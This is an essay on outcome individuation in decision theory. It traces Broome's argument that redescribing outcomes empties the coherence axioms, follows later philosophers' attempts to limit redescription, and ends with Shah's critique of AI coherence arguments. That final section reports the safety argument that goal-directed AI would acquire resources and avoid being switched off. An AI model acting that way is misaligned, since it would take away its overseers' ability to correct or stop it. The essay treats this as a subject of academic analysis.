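# Outcome individuation and the emptiness of coherence, from John Broome to AI alignment

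## Broome's argument that any preferences can be made consistent, 1991 to 1993

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Its basic notion is preference. In *Ethics out of Economics*, the philosopher John Broome (1999) adopts a definition from economics books: a person prefers A to B if she would choose A given a choice between them. Preferences rank outcomes. An outcome is what a choice leads to, as the decision problem describes it. A coarse description might count "a week in Rome" as one outcome, while a finer one separates "a week in Rome in the rain" from "a week in Rome in the sun". Outcome individuation is the question of when to count outcomes as different. Economists and philosophers have discussed it since the 1950s, and since 2018 it has also been part of the debate about whether advanced AI systems must behave as if they had goals.

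The standard theory of rational choice, expected utility theory, consists of a few consistency rules, or axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires an agent who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. The other two axioms concern gambles, which yield different outcomes with different probabilities. In *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, Baccelli and Mongin (2021) state independence, which requires an agent who prefers gamble p to gamble q to also prefer a mixture of p and a third gamble r to a mixture of q and r in the same proportion. A part that two gambles share must therefore not affect which one the agent prefers. Continuity, roughly, excludes outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others.

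John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s what follows from obeying these rules. By their theorem (the VNM theorem), there is then a function u that gives each outcome o a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

where p(o) is the probability of outcome o in gamble X.

The theorem gives no reason to obey the rules. The usual reason is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start and less money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells an example from 1955. An academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to the full professorship, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate professorship.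 The dean lets her swap contracts for $20 each time. After three swaps she has her original offer back and is $60 poorer.

### Maurice's preferences

Broome, who held chairs first in economics and then in philosophy, applies the methods of economics to philosophy in *Weighing Goods* (1991). One of his examples is Maurice (pp. 100–106, as cited in Filipović 2024, *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*). When offered two options at a time, Maurice chooses staying at home over visiting Rome, visiting Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying at home. His preferences are circular: H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H, where H, R and M stand for home, Rome and mountaineering, and ≻ means "is preferred to".

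Maurice's preferences have the same structure as those that ruined the professor, but he can explain them. He prefers staying home to visiting Rome because sightseeing in cities bores him, and he prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he dislikes being a coward and thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could have gone up a mountain. He doesn't think it cowardly to choose Rome over the mountains, because he sees that choice as cultured.

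The explanation is hard to dismiss, and there is a standard way to accept it without giving up transitivity. "Home" is too coarse a description. Staying at home when the alternative was Rome is merely comfortable, whereas staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering is comfortable and cowardly. Write these as two outcomes, H(R) and H(M), with the refused alternative in brackets. Maurice's ranking becomes

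H(R) ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H(M)

and the circle has opened into a line. Utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit it. Offered home or Rome, he compares 4 with 3 and stays at home; offered Rome or the mountains, he compares 3 with 2 and goes to Rome; offered the mountains or home, he compares 2 with 1 and packs his ropes. He maximizes utility every time.

Splitting an outcome in this way is called reindividuation, and in Maurice's case it looks more like a correction than a trick. Gustafsson defines a final outcome as a description that includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice cares about cowardice, so a description that omits it is incomplete. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses an example by the economist Amartya Sen that suits the same treatment. A guest picks one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for her host. She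 takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but she takes the small apple over the big one because taking the big one would be rude. Such cases are easy to make up because, as Filipović points out, they need only two or more features that matter to the agent and that clash in some pairings but not others.

### Why redescription always succeeds

Broome asked, "Where will it all end?" (p. 101). The redescription of Maurice's choices did not depend on cowardice being a respectable thing to care about, or on there being any reason at all. Filipović gives the example of an investor, Herb, whose only objective is a higher return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. He hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, but likes it when the alternative is Renault. These feelings have no bearing on the return, and Herb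 looks plainly confused. But if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, his preferences also form a consistent ranking, and the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit them as well as they fit Maurice's.

A general proof takes only a few lines. Attach to every option a tag that names the alternative against which it was on offer. Three options make three possible pairs, and each pair contains two tagged outcomes, so there are six:

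| Offer | What Maurice takes | What he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home, when Rome was the alternative | Rome, when home was the alternative |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome, when mountaineering was the alternative | Mountaineering, when Rome was the alternative |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering, when home was the alternative | Home, when mountaineering was the alternative |

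An agent can violate transitivity only if some outcome appears in two comparisons, as B does when the agent prefers A to B and B to C. Here each outcome appears in exactly one comparison, so no two preferences can form a chain and the transitivity rule never applies. This holds for any number of options, because n options give n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1) tagged outcomes, and each outcome belongs to only one pair.

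A utility function is just as easy to write down. It assigns 1 to whatever the agent takes, 0 to whatever the agent refuses, and equal numbers to both options where the agent is indifferent. Because the order of numbers is complete and transitive, so is the order of the six outcomes, and it agrees with every choice the agent makes. This holds for Maurice, Herb, and someone who decides each case by tossing a coin and then sticks to the result.

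When the options are gambles, the same prize can turn up in both, so the tag has to include the gamble that the agent took as well as the one it refused. If every prize of the gamble taken has utility 1 and every prize of the gamble refused has utility 0, the expected utilities are 1 and 0, whatever the probabilities. Preferences over all other gambles on these prizes can follow the expected utility formula, which makes them satisfy independence, continuity and the other axioms.

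A thought experiment by the French economist Maurice Allais, the best-known case against independence, shows how this works for that axiom. Baccelli and Mongin present it with an urn of 100 numbered balls and prizes in millions of francs. In the first choice, the agent can have 100 for certain or a gamble that pays 500 on balls 1 to 10, nothing on ball 11, and 100 on the remaining 89. In the second choice, those 89 balls pay nothing under either option, so the safer option pays 100 on balls 1 to 11 and the riskier one pays 500 on balls 1 to 10. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. Independence forbids this combination because the two choices differ only in what the 89 balls pay, which is the same for both options within each choice. The defender of the axiom replies that the outcome of drawing ball 11 after turning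 down a certain fortune is "nothing, with regret", while in the second choice it is plain "nothing". The choices then differ in more than the shared part, so the axiom no longer connects them and, in Baccelli and Mongin's words, "holds vacuously".

Others had seen the problem before Broome. Gustafsson traces the point to the 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes that also contains the money pump with the professor. Baccelli and Mongin quote the statistician Howard Raiffa, who complained in 1968 that after such a manoeuvre "no longer is zero the same as zero", and the psychologist Amos Tversky, who wrote in 1975 that without constraints on the description of consequences "the theory becomes empty". The emptiness problem is associated with Broome because of how he used it.

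The money pump also needs a fixed list of outcomes, so it cannot restore content to the rules on its own. Losing $60 for nothing is bad however one describes it, but the pump works only if the agent ends with the same thing that it had at the start, minus some money. Gustafsson considers an agent who declines the ruinous trade on the ground that "the full professorship, less a fee, when I could have kept it free of charge" is a different and worse outcome than the full professorship less a fee. If outcomes can be individuated as finely as one likes, an agent can always give that reply. Gustafsson therefore introduces a principle of individuation before he uses the money pump.

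### Comparisons that nobody can face

Once the outcomes are redescribed, Maurice's ranking contains four outcomes and therefore six pairs, but he could only ever face a choice between the outcomes in three of those pairs. For example, he can compare H(R), staying home when Rome was the alternative, with M, mountaineering, but only in thought. To give him that choice, someone would have to offer him home and mountaineering. Mountaineering would then be the alternative to home, so staying home would be H(M). Offering all three options at once does not help, because staying home would then mean refusing both Rome and the mountains, which is a further outcome.

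Broome calls a preference practical if a person could actually face a choice between the two options. Transitivity still constrains Maurice's preferences after the split. Since he ranks H(R) above R and R above M, he must rank H(R) above M, and he would be inconsistent if he sincerely denied that. But the emptiness result is that transitivity no longer excludes any pattern of practical preferences, because the other comparisons can always be filled in to make the whole consistent.

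It is not obvious what it means to have a preference in the other comparisons. If preference is defined as what one would choose, then to prefer H(R) to M is to be disposed to choose H(R) in a situation that cannot arise. Perhaps Maurice can report such a preference when asked, or imagine how he would feel, but nobody could observe him acting against it.

### Justifiers and requirements of indifference

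Broome concluded that something has to restrict redescription, and he offered two ways to do it. Under one, the principle of individuation by justifiers, two outcomes are distinct if and only if "they differ in a way that makes it rational" to prefer one to the other (page 103). He calls such a difference a justifier. According to Gustafsson's references, Broome had already proposed the principle in a 1990 paper.

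The alternative is a rational requirement of indifference. It lets theorists split outcomes as finely as they like, but requires the agent to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ by a justifier.

The principle of individuation concerns how outcomes are described and the requirement of indifference concerns preferences, but both find the same agents irrational. Suppose that nothing about having Volkswagen rather than Renault as the alternative could make it rational for Herb to prefer one purchase of Fiat shares to the other. Under the principle of individuation, there is then a single outcome, Fiat, and Herb's preferences are cyclic. Under the requirement of indifference, there are two outcomes, which Herb must rank equally. But he puts one above Renault and the other below Volkswagen, so by transitivity he must prefer the first to the second. In general, two outcomes merged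 into one occupy a single place in the ranking, as do two outcomes that must tie, so the remaining preferences face the same constraints. Broome therefore treats the two remedies as one condition. A justifier, he writes on page 104, "is simply the opposite of a rational requirement of indifference".

Broome argues that if staying at home really is cowardly when one has turned down mountaineering, Maurice has a justifier and his preferences are consistent (page 106). The difference between the outcomes must make a preference rational; it is not enough that Maurice feels a difference. Filipović explains that for Broome, a fact can be a justifier if it changes how good the outcome is.

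Maurice's and Herb's preferences have exactly the same form: each is a cycle among three options that becomes a consistent ranking when one option is divided into two. So if Maurice is rational and Herb is not, no rule about the form of preferences can explain the difference. Under this standard, the difference depends on whether cowardice matters and whether Herb's aversion does, which are questions about what is worth caring about.

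### The argument against the moderate Humean

Broome aimed this result at a view of practical reason that descends from David Hume. Broome (1993), *Can a Humean be moderate?*, defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference can be irrational, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over the scratching of one's little finger. An extreme Humean recognizes no rational constraints on preferences, but a moderate Humean holds that some *combinations* of preferences are irrational. She recognizes two kinds of constraint. The first links means to ends, so that if you prefer the result of action A to that of action B, and have no intrinsic preference between the actions themselves, it is irrational to prefer B. The second is consistency, for which she relies on the axioms of decision theory.

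Whether her position is stable matters because it is the usual philosophical reading of decision theory. The theory is supposed to apply to saints, misers and mountaineers alike, without evaluating what they want. Filipović describes it as a formal version of moderate Humeanism, on which practical rationality consists only in consistency. If the consistency rules exclude nothing, then on this view no other requirement constrains preferences.

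Mamou reconstructs Broome's reasoning as a sequence of numbered claims. Slightly rearranged, they are these:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering form a circle, and yet he seems rational.
3. Splitting "home" in two removes the circle, so Maurice does not break the rule after all.
4. If every such split is legitimate, transitivity excludes no pattern of practical preferences.
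5. To give the rule some content, one must either disallow certain splits or require indifference between certain of the resulting outcomes.
6. Both of these restrictions imply that some single preferences are irrational, whatever else the agent prefers.
7. A moderate Humean denies that any single preference is irrational, so she can accept neither restriction.

So she cannot stop transitivity from becoming empty, and she must allow every pattern of practical preferences, as the extreme Humean does.

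The argument does not depend on Maurice's example. Someone who thinks he is irrational can reject the second claim, but she must then explain why "home" may not be split into two outcomes, and forbidding that split is already a restriction of the kind at issue in the fifth claim. The fourth claim, the emptiness claim, can be proved.

The sixth claim needs more defence. A requirement of indifference openly forbids a preference. Under it, Herb may not favour one purchase of Fiat shares over the other. The principle of individuation also depends on a judgement about preferences, although it looks like a convention for listing outcomes that a Humean could adopt. To apply it, she has to decide whether a preference between two finely described outcomes would be rational, and on her own view the answer is always yes. Every difference is then a justifier, every split is legitimate, and the principle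 restricts nothing. It has force only for someone who thinks some of these preferences would be irrational, and that person is no longer a Humean.

Broome calls this result a penalty for the Humean, because she "will have to accept that rationality does not constrain practical preferences". She keeps the constraints on comparisons such as H(R) against M, but these amount to little, since she now disagrees with the extreme Humean only about preferences that no choice could express. The rule about means and ends does not obviously add much either, because it applies only to an agent with no intrinsic preference between the actions, and a Humean cannot forbid anyone to have one. Broome concludes that she "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

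Broome himself took the second way out, and it did little harm to his own project. *Weighing Goods* is about the structure of good, and in the preface Broome (1991) insists that a person's good may or may not depend on her preferences. Someone who already believes in facts about goodness can use them to decide which outcomes are different. The second way out is much harder to accept without that belief. The natural response then is to deny that Broome's two restrictions, both of which are judgments on single preferences, are the only ones available. Other philosophers have since proposed milder limits on redescription.

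## Philosophers' attempts to limit how finely outcomes are described, since 1993

Transitivity only puts outcomes in order, while independence is the rule that leads an agent to weight utilities by probabilities. Redescribing outcomes creates the same problem for both. According to Filipović, Broome raises the problem for independence, and James Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, raises it for continuity. Giving up transitivity and keeping the rest of expected utility theory would therefore not solve it. Much of the debate has been about Allais's two choices, in which a reasonable person seems to violate independence.

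### The Allais choices in numbers

Allais was not just predicting how people gamble. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasizes that he was arguing about "the rational man" and not the "real man". His agent faces these chances of winning, in millions of francs:

| Choice | Option | Nothing | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a certain prize | Safer | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| With a certain prize | Riskier | 1% | 89% | 10% |
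| Without a certain prize | Safer | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| Without a certain prize | Riskier | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The agent takes the certain prize when there is one and the riskier option when there is not. The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so let nothing have utility 0 and 500 million utility 1, and write x for the utility of 100 million. If the agent maximizes expected utility, taking the certain prize means that

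x > 0.10 + 0.89x, and so 0.11x > 0.10.

Taking the riskier option in the other choice means 0.10 > 0.11x. So x would have to be both above and below 10/11 (about 0.91), which means no utility function fits both choices.

Now count "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" as a separate outcome with utility r. It occurs only in the riskier option of the choice with a certain prize, where the condition becomes

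x > 0.10 + 0.89x + 0.01r.

The other condition is unchanged, and x = 0.9 and r = −0.2 satisfy both. In the first choice, the certain prize has an expected utility of 0.9 and the gamble 0.899, so the agent takes the certain prize. In the second, the safer option has 0.099 and the riskier one 0.1, so the agent takes the risk. Allais's agent can therefore maximize expected utility even if the regret is fairly mild.

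But x = 0.5 and r = −5 fit just as well, and so does any x between 0 and 10/11 if r is low enough. Lara Buchak made this into a dilemma in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) and in a later reply to Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs. No utility function fits the agent's choices if we describe outcomes coarsely, and too many fit if we describe them finely.

Offering the agent more gambles might narrow the range. Choices with no guaranteed prize would help fix x, and choices between a guaranteed fortune and various gambles would help fix r, but only if r stays the same across gambles. Losing on a 1% chance may feel different from losing on a 50% chance. If the description includes that difference too, every new gamble brings a new outcome with an unknown utility, and the agent's earlier choices no longer limit the later ones. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, a doctoral thesis at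 the London School of Economics, quotes Buchak's complaint that this "robs decision theory of some of its interpretive and prescriptive power".

Buchak's own theory, risk-weighted expected utility, keeps the coarse outcomes and changes the formula. A gamble's value is the utility of its worst prize plus each further step up in utility, with each step multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose the weight is the square of the chance and x = 0.5. The certain prize is worth 0.5, and the riskier alternative is worth 0.99² × 0.5 + 0.10² × 0.5, or about 0.495. When neither option is certain, the safer one is worth 0.11² × 0.5, or about 0.006, and the riskier one is worth 0.10² × 1 = 0.01. The agent therefore chooses as Allais thought reasonable, even though "nothing" is treated as the same outcome throughout. Buchak accepts that these choices violate independence.

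Others would keep the formula. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, report that Richard Bradley's 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* largely endorses redescription as a defence against Allais. Wolfgang Schwarz would also keep the formula and constrain the utility function instead, and he notes that Pettigrew has restated Buchak's model in that form. The dispute therefore seems to be partly about how the theory is written down. On either approach, the theory excludes some choices only because someone has added a limit on the weights or on the utilities.

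### Regret as an explanation

Baccelli and Mongin object that the regret explanation counts regret in only some outcomes. If regret matters, they argue, it should count wherever the agent might feel it. An agent who takes the certain 100 million and then sees ball 5 come up has missed out on 500 million, and may regret that too.

They therefore try an actual theory of regret, in which the agent finds the largest regret that each option could bring and chooses the option for which it is smallest. In both of Allais's choices, the safer option risks a regret of u(500) − u(100) and the riskier one a regret of u(100) − u(0). The choices differ only on balls 12 to 100, where both options pay the same and so bring no regret. An agent who plays safe in one choice for fear of regret must then also play safe in the other, which means that regret, properly worked out, does not explain Allais's pattern.

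Disappointment explains Allais's pattern better. A disappointed agent compares the prize with what the same gamble might have paid on other balls. The riskier option pays 139 million on average when the alternative is a certain prize, but only 50 million in the other choice, so drawing nothing is more disappointing in the first case. This reproduces the pattern, but only because the agent evaluates what one ball pays by looking at what the others pay, which independence was supposed to rule out. A defender of the axiom can include the disappointment in the description of the outcome, but then the axiom again holds only vacuously.

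Fine descriptions also create a technical problem for Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, in which the agent supplies her own probabilities. Savage assumes that for every outcome there is an act that produces it whatever happens. If the description of a gamble's prizes includes the anxiety of not knowing which one will come, as Faria supposes, this assumption requires an act that yields "100 million, with anxiety" in every case, although an agent who is certain of her prize has nothing to be anxious about. Broome saw this difficulty and thought the same theorem could probably be proved without the assumption, but he gave no proof. Faria does not regard such objections as a refutation, and concludes that different models suit different decisions.

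### Asking whether the agent really cares

The earliest proposals limited the features that a description may mention. According to Faria, Allais wanted to distinguish outcomes only by money, the economist Mark Machina by physically observable differences, and Sen by anything outside the mind. These limits give the rules content, but they also exclude some of the reasons people have for their preferences. Under Allais's limit, for example, Maurice cannot mention cowardice, and Sen's guest cannot mention manners.

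Dreier, whose paper later came up in the debate about AI, wanted a limit that a Humean could accept. He allows Maurice's redescription if Maurice really cares about the alternative he rejects. If Maurice had failed to notice that his choices went in a circle, or had noticed and not cared, he would be irrational. An observer could invent a preference that makes his choices consistent, but that does not show that Maurice has it.

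Dreier tests this with comparisons between options that nobody could be offered as a choice. To be consistent, Maurice must prefer H(R), staying home when Rome was the alternative, to mountaineering. He can imagine staying home without the cowardice and ask himself whether he would like it better than mountaineering. If he would not, his preferences are intransitive even after staying home is split into two outcomes. The test does not rule out any single preference, so it seems to give the moderate Humean what she needs.

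Mamou offers two counterexamples. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers staying home to Rome, because going to Italy when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. She has no evident preference for H(R) over mountaineering, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although she seems no less rational. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she happens to prefer H(R) to mountaineering. She passes the test, but that preference has nothing to do with why her choices are cyclic.

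These examples show that the test must fit the agent's reasons, but not that it is hopeless. Mauricette divides the outcome of going to Rome rather than that of staying home, so the comparison that matters for her is between Rome when mountaineering was the alternative and staying home. She presumably prefers Rome, since she loves the city and would not be homesick. Mamou anticipates a repair of this kind and replies that the agent would then have to check every such comparison. With ten options, there are 90 tagged outcomes and 4,005 pairs of them, of which the agent could actually face 45.

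Filipović's objection is more damaging, because it grants that people know what they would prefer in such imaginary cases. Herb, the investor who wants only a high return but whose choices among car shares go in a circle, can have all the extra preferences that Dreier asks for. He likes Fiat when Renault is the alternative, so he may well prefer buying Fiat in that situation to buying Volkswagen, and also to buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. His preferences are then transitive and he passes Dreier's test, yet his choices of shares still look confused. The test excludes people who are careless or insincere about their reasons, but it doesn't exclude any pattern of choices, since for every pattern there could be someone who sincerely cares in the way required.

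Even that limited test is hard to apply outside simple stories. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that it would help to ask Allais's agent whether "nothing" on ball 11 is one outcome or two. She may say she was afraid of regretting her choice, but that doesn't tell the theorist how she divides the outcomes.

### Leaving the description to another theory

Mamou's own answer to Broome, published online in 2018, is that the problem does not arise within decision theory, because the theory applies only to descriptions that already include everything relevant to the agent. Textbooks describe a bet by its money prizes on the assumption that the bettor does not also care about the colour of the ball. If she did, the colour would belong in the description. Maurice therefore cannot claim that the three-outcome and four-outcome descriptions are both complete. He is irrational if the three-outcome description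 is complete, but not if the four-outcome one is. Mamou leaves the question of which is complete to a separate "theory of representation".

Mamou argues for this division of labour with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most subjects prefer a programme that will save 200 of them to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the experimenters state the same programmes in terms of deaths, most subjects prefer the gamble to a programme under which 400 people will die. These preferences are inconsistent only if "200 are saved" and "400 die" describe the same outcome to the subjects. Mamou says that if a single theory settled both the description and the choice, one could never tell whether someone had described the problem badly or chosen badly.

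Mamou concludes that Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which allows coarse and fine descriptions side by side, also leaves open how outcomes should be described, so it does not remove the need for the separate theory. In Jeffrey's version, the value of staying home is the average of its values with and without cowardice, weighted by their probabilities. If these values are 1 and 4 and equally likely, staying home is worth 2.5, which puts it between Rome at 3 and mountaineering at 2, so the preferences don't form a circle. But Maurice always knows the alternative when he chooses. Offered home or Rome, he knows that staying home would not be cowardly, so he compares Rome's 3 with 4, not 2.5.

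This answers Broome if moderate Humeanism is only a view about what follows once the description is fixed, because the moderate Humean can then accept limits on redescription that come from outside that view. But Broome was asking whether rationality constrains what people choose, and the answer doesn't depend on which theory contains the constraint. Mamou admits that an argument against the Humean may still succeed at the earlier stage, where the agent settles the description.

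Filipović shows why it probably would. If the theory of representation counts whatever the agent cares about, then Herb is rational, because he cares which other share is on offer and his complete description therefore has four outcomes. The same interests determine both what the outcomes are and how Herb ranks them, so the ranking will seldom conflict with the description. If Fiat appears in two places in his ranking, his reason for placing it there divides it into two outcomes. If the theory instead leaves out some of the things Herb cares about, it requires him to treat as equal two outcomes that he does not find equal, which the Humean said rationality could never require. Mamou has therefore moved the problem to the theory of representation without making it easier.

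### Whether anyone can identify a justifier

Broome accepts a limit that comes from outside the agent's preferences. Filipović objects that nobody can apply it without circularity. Suppose Maurice has a different reason for choosing mountaineering over staying home: he would spend the day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after refusing to visit some. To decide whether feeling silly is a justifier, as cowardice supposedly is, we have to know whether it makes staying home worse. But according to Filipović, we can't know that without already knowing whether Maurice can rationally treat the two ways of staying home as different.

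If feeling silly counts, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat when he could have a Volkswagen should not, since both are unpleasant feelings that a particular alternative causes. To count one and not the other, Broome would need a list of permitted feelings. If feeling silly does not count, Maurice may ask why he should obey a rule that makes him give up something he values more.

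The charge of circularity is not quite fair to Broome, because he holds that facts about goodness make preferences rational, and not the other way round. But it is hard to find out what those facts are when the only evidence is our opinion of the preference.

An outside standard also makes rationality depend on circumstances. Whether staying home is cowardly, and whether that matters, varies with Maurice's society. Two people could then have the same preferences for the same reasons, but only one of them would be rational.

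### Whether money pumps supply the missing limit

A money pump seems to offer a more practical standard, because losing money for nothing is bad whatever one thinks of cowardice. Gustafsson has a version that works even on people who foresee it. Suppose that the professor with circular preferences holds the contract for the full professorship. The dean tells her that she can pay $20 to keep it and receive no further offers. If she refuses, he will offer her the associate professorship in exchange, and if she refuses that, the assistant professorship. Reasoning backwards, she sees that at the last step she would take the assistant professorship, which she prefers to the full one. At the step before, she would therefore take the associate professorship, which she prefers to the assistant one. So her present choice is between the full professorship less $20 and the associate professorship, and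 she pays. She could have kept the same contract for nothing by refusing every offer.

The professor can still reply that paying for what she could have had free is a different and worse outcome. To block that reply, Gustafsson adopts a principle of individuation close to Broome's, on which two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. (Unlike Gustafsson's, Broome's wording would also merge two outcomes so different that a rational person must leave them unranked.) He then argues that rationality requires indifference here. The professor can predict that if she refuses to pay, she will later trade the full professorship away. She has therefore already lost the chance to keep it free, and it is irrational to care about a sunk cost for its own sake. Gustafsson acknowledges that this is "a departure from a purely formal approach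 to decision theory".

An example of Machina's that Gustafsson discusses shows how much the argument depends on such judgements. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin favours Abigail, and the mother now prefers to give the treat to her. Like the professor, she seems to care about a possibility that is already gone. Gustafsson replies that she cares about fairness, and that Abigail's getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly. So the description of an outcome may include what might have happened when that bears on fairness, but not when it bears on having been exploited. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and we cannot derive it from money pumps. The judgement about fairness is not easy either.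 Faria notes that Broome, who had once counted unfairness as a property of outcomes, later changed his mind about a similar case.

Filipović asks whether consistent preferences over fine outcomes protect anyone from losing money through a series of trades. Maurice's preferences don't protect him, even though his ranking of the four fine outcomes is transitive. He starts with a mountaineering trip, pays to exchange it for a visit to Rome, then pays again to stay at home. When someone offers him the mountaineering trip, staying home becomes cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up with his original trip and less money.

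Broome didn't think this counted against Maurice, because the new offer takes away the comfortable stay at home that Maurice had paid for, as if someone "stole his shirt and then sold it back to him". Filipović replies that the trader knows nothing that Maurice doesn't know, and that if the axioms are worth obeying because they prevent losses, they should prevent losses like this one.

Both have a point. The loss does not show that Maurice is irrational, but then no loss of this kind can show that anyone else is irrational until we know which outcomes are the same. A money pump involves trading things such as tickets and contracts, so it relies on a coarse description of outcomes. Filipović (2023) concludes in *The Problem of Reindividuation and Money-Pump Arguments* that a defender of Mamou's proposal must either accept Broome's conclusions or stop using money pumps to justify the axioms.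 The 2024 article extends this conclusion to every proposal that allows finer description.

Whether people actually lose money to money pumps does little to settle this debate. Filipović cites a review of more than 100 studies of people who break the axioms, which found no evidence that they had been exploited by money pumps. Gustafsson does not think this finding undermines the money-pump argument, because people who change their preferences when faced with a pump have learned the argument's intended lesson.

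### Keeping outcomes coarse

Filipović proposes to do without fine description, since every limit on it seems either too weak or in need of a further theory of value. Outcomes would be things that a person can choose, exchange and end up with, whatever the alternatives were. They could still include some history. A stolen $100 differs from a $100 gift, for example, because someone could end up with either one regardless of what else was on offer. But "home, when the alternative was mountaineering" would not count as an outcome, and it seems that "nothing, after turning down a certain fortune" would not either.

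Transitivity then has content again, since the same outcome can appear in several comparisons. But Maurice now violates it, and Filipović does not want to call him irrational. Filipović therefore denies that the rules hold everywhere. When people compare options on two or more features that matter only in some pairings, they may rationally have circular preferences if they choose by a suitable method. One candidate is to take the first option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If Maurice finds all three holidays acceptable, he takes whichever comes up first and so never goes round in a circle.

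Filipović calls this a modest proposal and leaves open which methods suit which situations. Until someone says where transitivity applies, it is unclear what the rule excludes. Herb could also satisfice and avoid the pump, so the method alone does not distinguish him from Maurice. A standard that Filipović takes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer might distinguish them. Gigerenzer judges a decision rule by how well it performs in a given environment, for example by its accuracy and the effort it saves. One can measure whether Herb's way of choosing shares earns the high return he wants, but it is much less clear what to measure for Maurice, who wants to be comfortable and also brave.

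## Rohin Shah's use of the argument against AI coherence theorems, 2018

Philosophers use the consistency rules to judge agents, and writers on AI safety have also used them to predict how a very capable AI system would behave. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, the philosopher Adam Bales outlines "a surprisingly simple argument", inspired by Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, that artificial general intelligence will behave as if it maximizes expected utility. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018) that such a prediction is much weaker than it looks if almost any behaviour fits that description.

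### From consistency to danger

Yudkowsky himself stated the argument in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained technical subjects. In its version of the money pump, an agent with circular preferences among three cities takes three taxi rides at $50 each and ends up back in Berkeley, $150 poorer.

Yudkowsky does not assume that the agent wants to be rational. Whatever makes an agent more capable, whether programmers, training or the agent's changes to itself, will tend to remove such losses if they are easy to detect. Any inconsistency that humans could predict is easy to detect, so a highly optimized agent should show none. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky adds that a powerful AI might still go in circles where the right answer is too hard to compute, but then humans would not notice either.

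Shah was attacking a longer argument that many readers took from such texts:

1. An agent that breaks the rules of expected utility theory is using a strategy that some other strategy beats.
2. A superintelligent agent would notice any such failure that humans could notice, and would fix it if that was worth the cost.
3. To humans, it will therefore look like an expected utility maximizer.
4. Expected utility maximizers are dangerous, because they pursue goals, and almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.
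5. So a superintelligent agent will be dangerous.

Shah accepts the third step but says that we learn almost nothing from it. The fourth step is true of goal-directed agents, which Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Shah does not define the term and relies on intuition for its meaning. He argues that an agent can maximize expected utility without being goal-directed in this sense.

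### A utility function for any behaviour

A policy is a rule that says which action an agent takes after every possible history, and a history is the whole sequence of observations and actions so far. For any policy, Shah defines a utility function

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and one that departs from it scores less.

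One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. Suppose its builder filled a list with random numbers and wired it to the motors, and the first four numbers move the robot left, right, right, left. U gives 1 for moving left at the first step, 1 for moving right at the second, and so on. Of the 16 possible sequences of four moves, only the robot's scores 4. If the robot instead draws its numbers as it goes, we can count each draw as an observation, and its policy is to move according to the latest draw. Either way, the robot maximizes utility, although it doesn't calculate anything or steer toward any goal.

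Shah cites an earlier paper for the construction, and one of its authors, David Krueger, found a flaw in his version. The scores add up over time, so an agent can gain by making the run longer. Suppose that the policy ends the run at the second step. If the agent disobeys once, at that step, and then obeys for three more, it scores more than if it had obeyed throughout:

| Run | Score at each step | Total | Utility of the whole history after the repair |
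|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys and stops after two steps | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Disobeys at step two, then obeys three times | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |

Shah replied that he had assumed the run never ends. Without that assumption, the argument can be fixed by assigning utilities to whole histories, with 1 for every history the policy could produce and 0 for all others. An agent that follows the policy then has an expected utility of 1, whatever happens in the world, and an agent that departs from it with probability q has an expected utility of 1 − q.

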